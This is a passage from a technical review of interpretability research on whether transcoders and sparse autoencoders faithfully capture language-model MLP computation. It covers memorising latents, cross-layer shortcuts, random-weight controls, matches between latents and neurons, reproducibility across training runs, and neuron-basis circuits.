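A memorising latent gives the wrong response when the input changes slightly. Suppose x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9 while x₂ and x₃ stay at 1. The layer lowers y₁ to 0.9 and leaves y₂ and y₃ unchanged. The memorising latent's activation falls to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs. The layer's Jacobian from these three inputs to the three outputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising latent's has ones everywhere.

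Olah's remedy is to add a penalty for this mismatch to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The full penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 in the example. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, each Jacobian would have about 6.6 million entries per token, so the full calculation would take a lot of compute. Olah picks a random direction v and compares J_MLP v with J_TC v, which are the MLP's and the transcoder's responses to a small change along v. The squared difference, averaged over many random directions, is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, adding this penalty removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three repeated numbers stayed slightly rotated.

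A transcoder can partly avoid this penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they add little to a penalty on total activation, but their steep slopes can improve the match. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents helps prevent this.

The remedy is harder to apply if the layer computes in superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When that feature is active, the Jacobian should contain one strong component for it and about nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that recovered only the active feature would leave out the weak components, so Olah doesn't think it should match the Jacobian exactly. A mismatch could mean that the transcoder has learned a mechanism the layer doesn't use, or that it has removed interference, as proponents of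 computation in superposition hope it will.

A poor match can also result from sparsity alone. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents. A poor match is therefore not enough to identify memorising latents.

Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and a toy model can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in language models. Real models very likely memorise some inputs too, and for those inputs a memorising latent would be a correct description. One could check a latent for a licence text by slightly changing the layer's input on that text and seeing whether the real layer's output changes as the latent predicts.

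Transcoders are also limited in how far they can depart from the layer's mechanism, because they must produce each layer's output after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) similarly argues that transcoders are less free than SAEs to find convenient but unfaithful solutions, because they have to reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs. But the memorising latent reproduces the layer's behaviour on p perfectly, so this requirement doesn't rule it out.

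### Shortcuts across layers

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because their latents can also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a model whose weights the researchers set by hand. The model takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

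e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same is true of g and h for the other pair. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own dimension, so nothing is in superposition.

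The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents per input, all in the first layer. Only eight latents were ever active. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the formula true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected an equal pair and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

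No second-layer latent ever fired, even though the real model needs its second-layer neuron to produce the answer. The cross-layer transcoder had replaced a two-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Separate transcoders trained for each layer also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, and the second-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

The cross-layer transcoder used eight latents to imitate five neurons, and all eight were in a layer with only four neurons. The model had no superposition, and the extra latents came from listing combinations of inputs.

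The researchers trace the shortcut to the training objective. Some first-layer latents must be active to reconstruct the first layer, and letting them also write to the second layer doesn't increase the number of active latents. Some objectives also penalise the size of a latent's decoder, but the penalty is usually based on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Writing equally strongly to N layers then incurs only √N times the penalty of writing to one. With four layers the penalty doubles, whereas four separate latents would quadruple it. The researchers suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, but they haven't trained a transcoder this way.

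This incentive can't fully explain the result in the toy model. A transcoder that copied the five neurons would also be perfectly accurate, and on average only 1.25 of its latents would be active, one from the first layer and 0.25 from the second. So training produced a shortcut that was less sparse than the real mechanism.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. A test on Gemma 2 2B traced contributions to the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from latents in the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly over the whole model.

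The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The single-layer transcoders had latents for forms of "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer transcoder. There, the model seemed to be looking up a memorised text from its individual words.

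The researchers favour the first account but acknowledge that the model might use a lookup, in which case the single-layer transcoders would have added the intermediate steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence, which they also call preliminary, for their suspicion of cross-layer transcoders. In one for Gemma 2 2B and another for Llama 3.2 1B, latents that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer.

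The largest latent counts come from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders that write only to their own layer and so can't take this shortcut. The problem matters more for Ameisen and colleagues' results on their 18-layer model, many of which came from a cross-layer transcoder.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another way to test how much of a dictionary comes from the model is to restrict what the dictionary can learn and see what gets worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so training could change only each latent's threshold and what it wrote. In a third, they let the decoder train but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

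The table compares the scores that they report for these restricted SAEs and for fully trained ones.

| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the third version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component 0.6 times its length in any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so training can still change it considerably.

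Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 of the 3,200 features, some of which were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, so even a dictionary of the right size can consist mostly of wrong latents.

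These experiments used SAEs, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found related signs in transcoders. Many of the transcoders' latents stayed close to their random initial weights or did not reappear when training started from different random weights.

### Models with random weights

One can also randomise the language model's weights and train the dictionary normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised everything in one version, kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) in another, and used the models' original weights from before training in a third. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained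 model with random noise, so that the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension of the vectors they reconstructed, or 262,144 for the largest model. Heap and colleagues ran the fuzzing test, which measures how accurately latents can be described, on 100 latents from each SAE. For the larger models, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models. In the smallest models, though, latents from the random versions were clearly harder to describe accurately. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores also separated trained from random weights in a one-layer model.

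The random and trained models did differ in how many distinct tokens each latent responded to. In the random models, latents tended to fire on one token or a few, such as "small" or "tasks", in both early and late layers. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in deeper layers. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues say that some latents from trained models clearly arise from learned computation, and that their results don't show SAEs to be uninformative. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, so the average score can be high even if few latents are of the more complex kind.

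Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar scores. The text or the token embeddings may already have a sparse structure, which a random network preserves, much as a layer that only rotates its input would. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser, or appear to. When Heap and colleagues passed a set of word vectors through a small random MLP, SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the original vectors. Even the outputs for unstructured noise were nearly as easy to reconstruct as those for structured data. They found some support for both explanations and didn't determine which matters more.

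All of these dictionaries were SAEs trained on the residual stream, so none imitated an MLP layer. The results undermine description scores as evidence for learned features, and that includes the high scores of transcoders. They don't measure how many transcoder latents would appear without training.

The closest experiment on an MLP layer's computation is by Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on a layer's inputs and another on its outputs, and used the Jacobian to measure how strongly each active input latent affected each active output latent. They also trained pairs with an extra penalty that favoured few strong effects. In Pythia-410M, an output latent depended on far fewer input latents when the model was trained than when its weights were random. The penalty also made a much larger difference in the trained model.

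Training therefore changes how the layer connects its inputs to its outputs, and description scores can miss this change. It is still not evidence of many nonlinear functions, because most of the connections that Farnik and colleagues checked were close to linear on a given token. In 97.7% of the pairs, lowering the input latent by 1 changed the output latent by almost exactly the amount expected from the slope of their connection. These slopes could vary from one token to another.

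A random-weight control for transcoders would be more useful if it scrambled only the MLP layer. The layer would then receive the same inputs, including any features in superposition and any combinations that earlier layers had computed. One could train transcoders of the same width on the real and scrambled layers, match the transcoders for accuracy and L0, and compare their latents.

Suppose the transcoder for the real layer had 175,000 latents that ever fired, and the one for the scrambled layer had 150,000. A transcoder could then reach most of the real layer's count even if the layer had learned nothing. This wouldn't prove that the latents were artefacts, since a wide random layer can make many functions readable too. The similar counts also wouldn't rule out learned computation, because the two transcoders could have entirely different latents.

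Repeating the word-pair test on the scrambled layer would be more informative than comparing totals. If the scrambled layer's transcoder had specialised latents for about as many pairs as the real layer's, the layer's training could not be the reason for those latents. If it had far fewer, the real layer's specialised latents would probably depend on something the layer had learned.

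## Whether the latents match the layer's own neurons and derivatives

Latents and neurons have the same form, so comparing a latent's weights with the neurons' weights is one way to find out whether the latent corresponds to anything in the layer.

An early experiment, *sparse mlp distillation*, made this comparison for a tiny model trained on simple stories. The imitation had four times as many units as the layer had neurons, and 29% of its units, or about one per neuron, wrote in almost the same direction as one of the neurons. These "neuron simulators" were active much more often than the other units and contributed most to reproducing the layer's output, but they were harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski made a much larger comparison, using 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

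### Neuron features

A neuron feature is a latent that matches a single sign-split neuron in both what it reads and what it writes. Its encoder must match the neuron's input direction for that sign (gᵢ + uᵢ or gᵢ − uᵢ), and its decoder must match the same neuron's output direction, each with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches don't happen by chance, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the highest cosine similarity between a random direction and 20,480 others is only about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a visibly separate cluster.

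The table gives results for layers two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is the share of all latent activations that came from neuron features.

| Model | Sign-split neurons | Latents | Neuron features | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13,824 | 262,144 | 15,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20,480 | 262,144 | 23,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
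| Gemma 3 12B | 30,720 | 262,144 | 41,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43,008 | 262,144 | 97,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (narrow) | 28,672 | 32,768 | 13,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (wide) | 28,672 | 131,072 | 21,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of the latents but account for most of the activations, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, about 47 latents are active on a typical token, and about 30 are neuron features. The other 17 come from the roughly 150,000 remaining latents. There are still seven times as many of these as sign-split neurons, so this result doesn't refute the counting argument. Proponents of superposed computation would expect most of the functions to be rare.

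The 27B model has more than two neuron features for every sign-split neuron. So latents can outnumber the things in the layer they correspond to, even when the correspondence is clear.

Neuron features differ from their neurons in that they fire only about a third as often (a median of 0.34 on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B). The neuron's activation still predicted very well when the latent fired, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. The latent mostly fires when its neuron is strongly active and stays off for weaker activations, which tend to be harder to interpret.

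Neuron features were less common in the early layers of the Gemma 3 models, but not in those of Qwen 3 1.7B. With a threshold of 0.7, they accounted for 22% of the activations in the first half of Gemma 3 4B and 53% in the second half. The shares were 12% and 43% in the 12B model, and 26% and 14% in Qwen 3 1.7B. Shabalin and Piotrowski also traced which latents contributed to particular predictions. When they kept only the ten most influential latents per token in Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up about 60% of those in the last third of the model and 13% in the first third.

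This fits earlier evidence that early layers do more of their computing in superposition. Alternatively, early neurons may mix more meanings, so training that rewards sparsity is less likely to produce latents that match them. Either way, early layers, where the word-pair latents were found, seem the best place to look for functions that individual neurons don't compute, though most of Shabalin and Piotrowski's closer tests used layer 22 of 34.

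Mixture-of-experts models are a useful comparison because their layers have so many neurons. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 sign-split neurons, so a transcoder of the usual width has about one latent for each sign-split neuron. If training worked perfectly, every latent could be a neuron feature, but only 15.8% were, and they covered only about a quarter of the neurons. Most latents can therefore fail to match a neuron even when the layer has enough neurons for all of them, so a failed match is weak evidence that the layer computes an extra function.

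### Comparing derivatives

A latent could also be faithful to the layer without resembling any one neuron, by combining several. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared Jacobians too. An active latent with encoder e and decoder d contributes the matrix d eᵀ to the transcoder's Jacobian, which says that a small change in the input along e changes the output along d. Adding up these matrices for the active latents gives J_TC, and one can do the same for just the neuron features or just the rest. The comparison with the layer's Jacobian uses the measure that Lindsey and colleagues had used for MOLTs:

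cos(J_MLP, J_TC) = ⟨J_MLP, J_TC⟩ / (‖J_MLP‖ ‖J_TC‖)

Here ⟨J_MLP, J_TC⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A score of 1 means the matrices are the same apart from their scale.

On Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other latents together scored about 0.05. Late layers in the 12B and 27B models showed the same pattern, except that the other latents did better in the last few layers. Keeping only the layer's most active neurons, as many as there were active latents, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers.

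A latent can do well on this test without copying a neuron. Suppose four equally active neurons read four perpendicular directions and write four perpendicular directions. A latent that copies one of them scores ½, and so does a latent that reads the sum of the four input directions and writes the sum of the four output directions. So if the latents outside the neuron features were combinations of a few strongly active neurons, they should have scored much higher than 0.05. A shortage of these latents doesn't explain the low score either, since they make up nearly half of the active latents in later layers.

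But if the layer computes in superposition, a latent can reproduce its output perfectly and still score poorly. The design with random subsets has 1,000 variables and 10,000 neurons, each of which reads about 100 variables. When two variables are on, only the roughly 100 neurons that read both are active. An ideal transcoder reproduces the layer's output for this input with one latent, which reads the two variables and writes the combined output of the 100 neurons. Yet each of those neurons also reads about 100 other variables, whose derivatives make up most of the layer's Jacobian, so the ideal latent's score is √(2/102), or 0.14. If each neuron read 800 variables, the score would be 0.05.

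In this example, a transcoder that copied all 100 active neurons would score a perfect 1, although none of those neurons isolates the AND. The test favours neuron features however the layer's functions are arranged, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. This is an example of the blurring that led Olah to doubt that a good transcoder should match the Jacobian exactly.

The result is therefore evidence against superposed computation in which each extra function depends on a few strongly active neurons. It is much weaker evidence against functions spread thinly over hundreds of neurons. Latents that memorise repeated text would also match the layer's derivatives badly, so the score cannot distinguish them from latents that capture these thinly spread functions.

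Derivatives are also limited because they describe only the effects of very small changes. When b₁ and b₂ are both 1, ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), which computes an AND, has the same derivatives as the linear function b₁ + b₂. Telling them apart requires a change large enough to turn the AND off, which Shabalin and Piotrowski's test doesn't include.

### Removing the latents for addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski did make larger changes for neurons whose function other researchers had already worked out. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Each group of these neurons follows the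 sum in cycles of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A group with a cycle of 10, for instance, tracks the last digit.

These neurons write mainly into a 16-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for latents that write into it and found between 48 and 87 in each. Of the 87 in the wide Llama transcoder, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the 28 neurons. The 28 neurons count as 56 sign-split neurons, so this is close to one latent per sign-split neuron. These latents do not resemble a table with a separate entry for every pair of numbers, which is how the digit-pair latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku had made addition look.

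The researchers then subtracted these latents' contributions from the layer's output and measured how often the model still added correctly.

| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 latents that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | no noticeable change |

Removing the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points, which leaves some doubt about Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. If the 24 had no connection to addition, removing them should have made little difference, whether or not the 63 were also removed. Accuracy doesn't have to fall in proportion to the signal removed, so the 24 might carry a weak copy of the signal that matters only once the rest is gone.

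Only ten of the 24 latents were active on addition prompts. Predicting their activations from the 28 neurons required using all 28. A function spread over many neurons would produce this result, but so might a latent that had not finished training.

### Agreement between training runs

Another way to test latents, without comparing them to neurons, is to retrain the transcoder from different random weights. If a latent reflects something in the model, it should reappear.

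Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this with SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired up the latents from two runs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoders and the decoders had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to describe, so a latent can be interpretable without appearing in another run.

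Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same threshold to pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The last column of the table follows from the others.

| Latents | Recurring | Neuron features | Both | Recurring, but not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
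| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as wide only doubled the number of recurring latents, bringing it close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. If we count only recurring latents, these transcoders are not evidence that the layer computes many more functions than it has sign-split neurons.

In the widest transcoder, fewer than half of the recurring latents were neuron features, so the agreement between the totals does not reflect a one-to-one match. The number of recurring latents that matched no neuron grew fivefold over the range and was still rising at the end.

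A latent that doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random weights. Some latents almost never reappeared, but as a group they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. They reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because each SAE divided the plane differently.

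A transcoder might do the same with a continuous family such as years, so its latents could describe something real without being separate functions. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the unstable latents did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

### Closeness to the initial weights

Many of the transcoders' latents may fail to recur across runs for the simpler reason that training barely moved them. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each encoder direction with its random starting direction. The median cosine similarity was close to zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the others, some of which were above 0.8. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each run starts from different random directions, so latents that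 stay near them are unlikely to match.

Longer training might move more of them. These transcoders were trained on about half a billion tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between SAEs grows with training time. But longer training may not remove the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

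Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting the encoders at the neurons' input directions, with a little noise added. After training, 92% of the latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. For transcoders with 32 active latents per token, starting from the neurons changed the quality of the imitation only slightly. FVU rose from 0.195 to 0.209, while KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16.

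The direction of many encoders therefore seems to have little effect on the training objective. Most latents in these dictionaries keep the direction they start with, whether random or neuron-like, so their encoders are weak evidence of what the layer reads. The neuron features that form after a random start are much better evidence, because training had to turn them towards the neurons.

### The recurring latents that match no neuron

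The results so far mostly favour the view that neurons are the only parts of the layer that transcoders reliably find, although JumpReLU transcoders are an important exception. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained several kinds of transcoder with 262,144 latents on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, using two sets of training code.

| Transcoder | Recurring latents | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, first code | 21,000 | 14,000 |
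| TopK, second code | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| JumpReLU, second code | 67,000 | 13,000 |

At least 54,000 of the JumpReLU transcoder's recurring latents match no neuron, which is the strongest remaining evidence that the layer computes functions beyond its neurons. The recurring latents alone outnumber the sign-split neurons by more than three to one, so the counting argument no longer depends on latents that disappear when the transcoder is retrained.

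Random initial weights can't explain these latents. Among 262,144 random directions, the best match for a given latent would have a similarity of about 0.09, while a latent counts as recurring only if its encoder and decoder both reach at least 0.7. In the one JumpReLU run for which Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the starting weights, most of the latents still in use had also turned far from their starting directions, including those that weren't neuron features.

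If a latent recurs in both runs, something common to the runs produced it. That could be the layer, but the runs also share the training text and the vectors that enter the layer. If the layer only rotated an input that held many features in superposition, two good transcoders would find the same features, and nearly every latent would recur although the layer had computed none of them. Latents for combinations that are common in text could also recur without the layer having computed them.

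A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues limits this explanation without ruling it out. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, almost all of the stable latents disappeared. Patterns in text alone therefore don't explain the stable latents, at least for SAEs on that model. But in a trained model, each layer receives vectors that earlier layers have organised, so a transcoder could find the same latents every time because of what those layers learned, even if the layer it imitates only passes the information on.

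The figure of 67,000 depends on the dictionary as well as the layer. The JumpReLU transcoder had 202,000 latents that fired on a small sample of text, while the TopK transcoder trained with the same code had 83,000. If nearly all the recurring latents were among these, about a third of the active latents recurred in each transcoder. The JumpReLU transcoder would then have more recurring latents mainly because more of its latents were active. The extra ones may be just as real, but another training method could produce a different total for the same layer.

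How many of an SAE's latents reappear across training runs also depends on the type of SAE. On one layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half of the latents in a typical TopK SAE reappeared in nearly every run, compared with about 80% for SAEs trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the 54,000 latents and didn't run the derivative test on them separately. One could scramble the layer's weights, keep its inputs the same, and count how many latents still recur. This would help show whether the layer's learned weights are needed to explain the latents.

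## How much of the layer's work single neurons explain

Researchers can also test, without a transcoder, how well a layer's strongly active neurons account for what the layer does. If they account for nearly all of it, we don't need the extra latents to explain the layer. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, and the neurons accounted for more than most researchers had expected.

However, a layer can use few neurons on each input and still compute more functions than it has neurons. In the random-subset layer, only about 100 of the 10,000 neurons fire when two variables are on, yet the layer computes about fifty ANDs per neuron. So we need to know how many functions each neuron helps compute, as well as how many neurons are active on each input.

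### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly the model preferred the right form of the verb ("are" or "is") to the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to score every neuron's contribution to this preference. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Their main measure was

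faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average preference for the right verb. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons free to vary, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons do the whole job. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, fixing only the chosen neurons, which should bring the ratio down to 0 if no other neurons can do the job.

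On the order of 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and with about 200, both scores were nearly perfect. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller for the same faithfulness. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer instead, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller.

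They also studied questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. These groups matched the ones Anthropic researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to find in another model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

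One can evidently trace these behaviours without a dictionary. But the agreement test fixes the other neurons at their averages, so it explains only the difference between singular and plural prompts, not whatever else the layers do on both. A circuit of 100 or 200 neurons is also compatible with superposed computation, since each AND in the random-subset layer uses about 100 neurons. To tell whether the circuit computes in superposition, one would have to check whether the agreement neurons also serve many unrelated behaviours.

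According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) showed that neurons with a threshold applied to their activations can match learned dictionaries on standard interpretability benchmarks. This result also favours neurons, but the benchmarks don't measure how many functions the layer computes.

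### Replacing the layers with their strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a broader test on ordinary web text. For each token, they kept only the most active sign-split neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. These neurons alone approximated the layer's output poorly. On Gemma 3 4B their FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. This is probably due to a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after the MLP.

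The researchers then trained a matrix W and a constant b to correct the combined output y of the neurons they had kept:

ŷ = W y + b

With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a higher FVU. This was true across the models tested.

KL divergence measures only errors that change the model's prediction, so this split suggests that transcoders reproduce parts of the layer's output that have little effect on the prediction. A latent that exists to reproduce those parts probably doesn't correspond to a function the layer learned, because training rewards a model only for its predictions.

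Adding a second matrix that reads the layer's input lowered the neurons' FVU further but did not improve their KL divergence. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. Its main text says the addition closes some of the gap with transcoders, while its appendix says the neurons outperform them.

The correction weakens the comparison, though it can't supply missing nonlinear functions. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and writes along vᵢ, then

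W y = Σᵢ aᵢ (W vᵢ)

where the sum runs over the neurons kept. Each neuron still adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and W only changes which vector. For Gemma 3 4B, W has about 6.6 million entries, or 8% of the number of parameters in the MLP layer.

The larger problem is that the correction was trained directly to lower KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to match the layer's output. The corrected layers could also learn to make up for one another's errors. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training. The result shows that a few dozen strong activations per layer carry enough information to predict the next token about as well as transcoders do, but not that neurons are better units than latents.

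Some of the transcoders did better on a different measure, the replacement score. It is calculated from an attribution graph, which traces how units contribute to a prediction, and it is the share of influence that passes through the units instead of through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than uncorrected neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not.

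### Finding concepts in neurons and latents

If neurons mix many functions and latents separate them, a single latent should usually detect a concept better than a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks covering properties such as sentiment, language and toxicity. For each task, they chose the neurons or latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a simple classifier on them. The table gives the average AUC with one unit (a neuron or latent) and with 16. The last column gives the number of tasks on which one neuron did better, one latent did better, or neither was clearly better.

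| Model | One neuron | One latent | 16 neurons | 16 latents | Tasks won (neuron / latent / tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (wide) | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 80 / 15 / 18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 / 18 / 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83 / 13 / 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 / 8 / 18 |

The neurons did better even though there were far more latents to choose from. One possible reason is that a wide transcoder divides a broad concept among many latents, so no single latent covers all of it. This can fully explain the result only if the division is very fine, because the neurons still did slightly better with 16 units.

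The transcoders consistently won only on the tasks about word pairs. The neurons therefore did well on broad, common concepts, and a layer could easily have fewer of those than it has neurons. The counting argument requires a very large number of narrow functions, and the latents did better on the narrowest concepts tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski also caution that a unit can score well by tracking something that is merely correlated with the concept.

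### How many neurons a token needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero on every token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They did not train any correction for the removed activations, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointing out that the test left one part of each MLP layer untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts chosen for a token (320 of 4,096), but with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% of them had to be kept to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

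Dense models, which use the whole MLP layer on every token, needed a larger share. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured the share of its neurons each model had to keep on a token to stay within the 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, the 27B. That is about 4,600 neurons per layer in the 27B model, whereas the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for one of the model's layers has an L0 of 41. Gemma 3 4B is between the smallest and largest models in size, so it should need between 2,200 and 3,900 of its 10,240 neurons.

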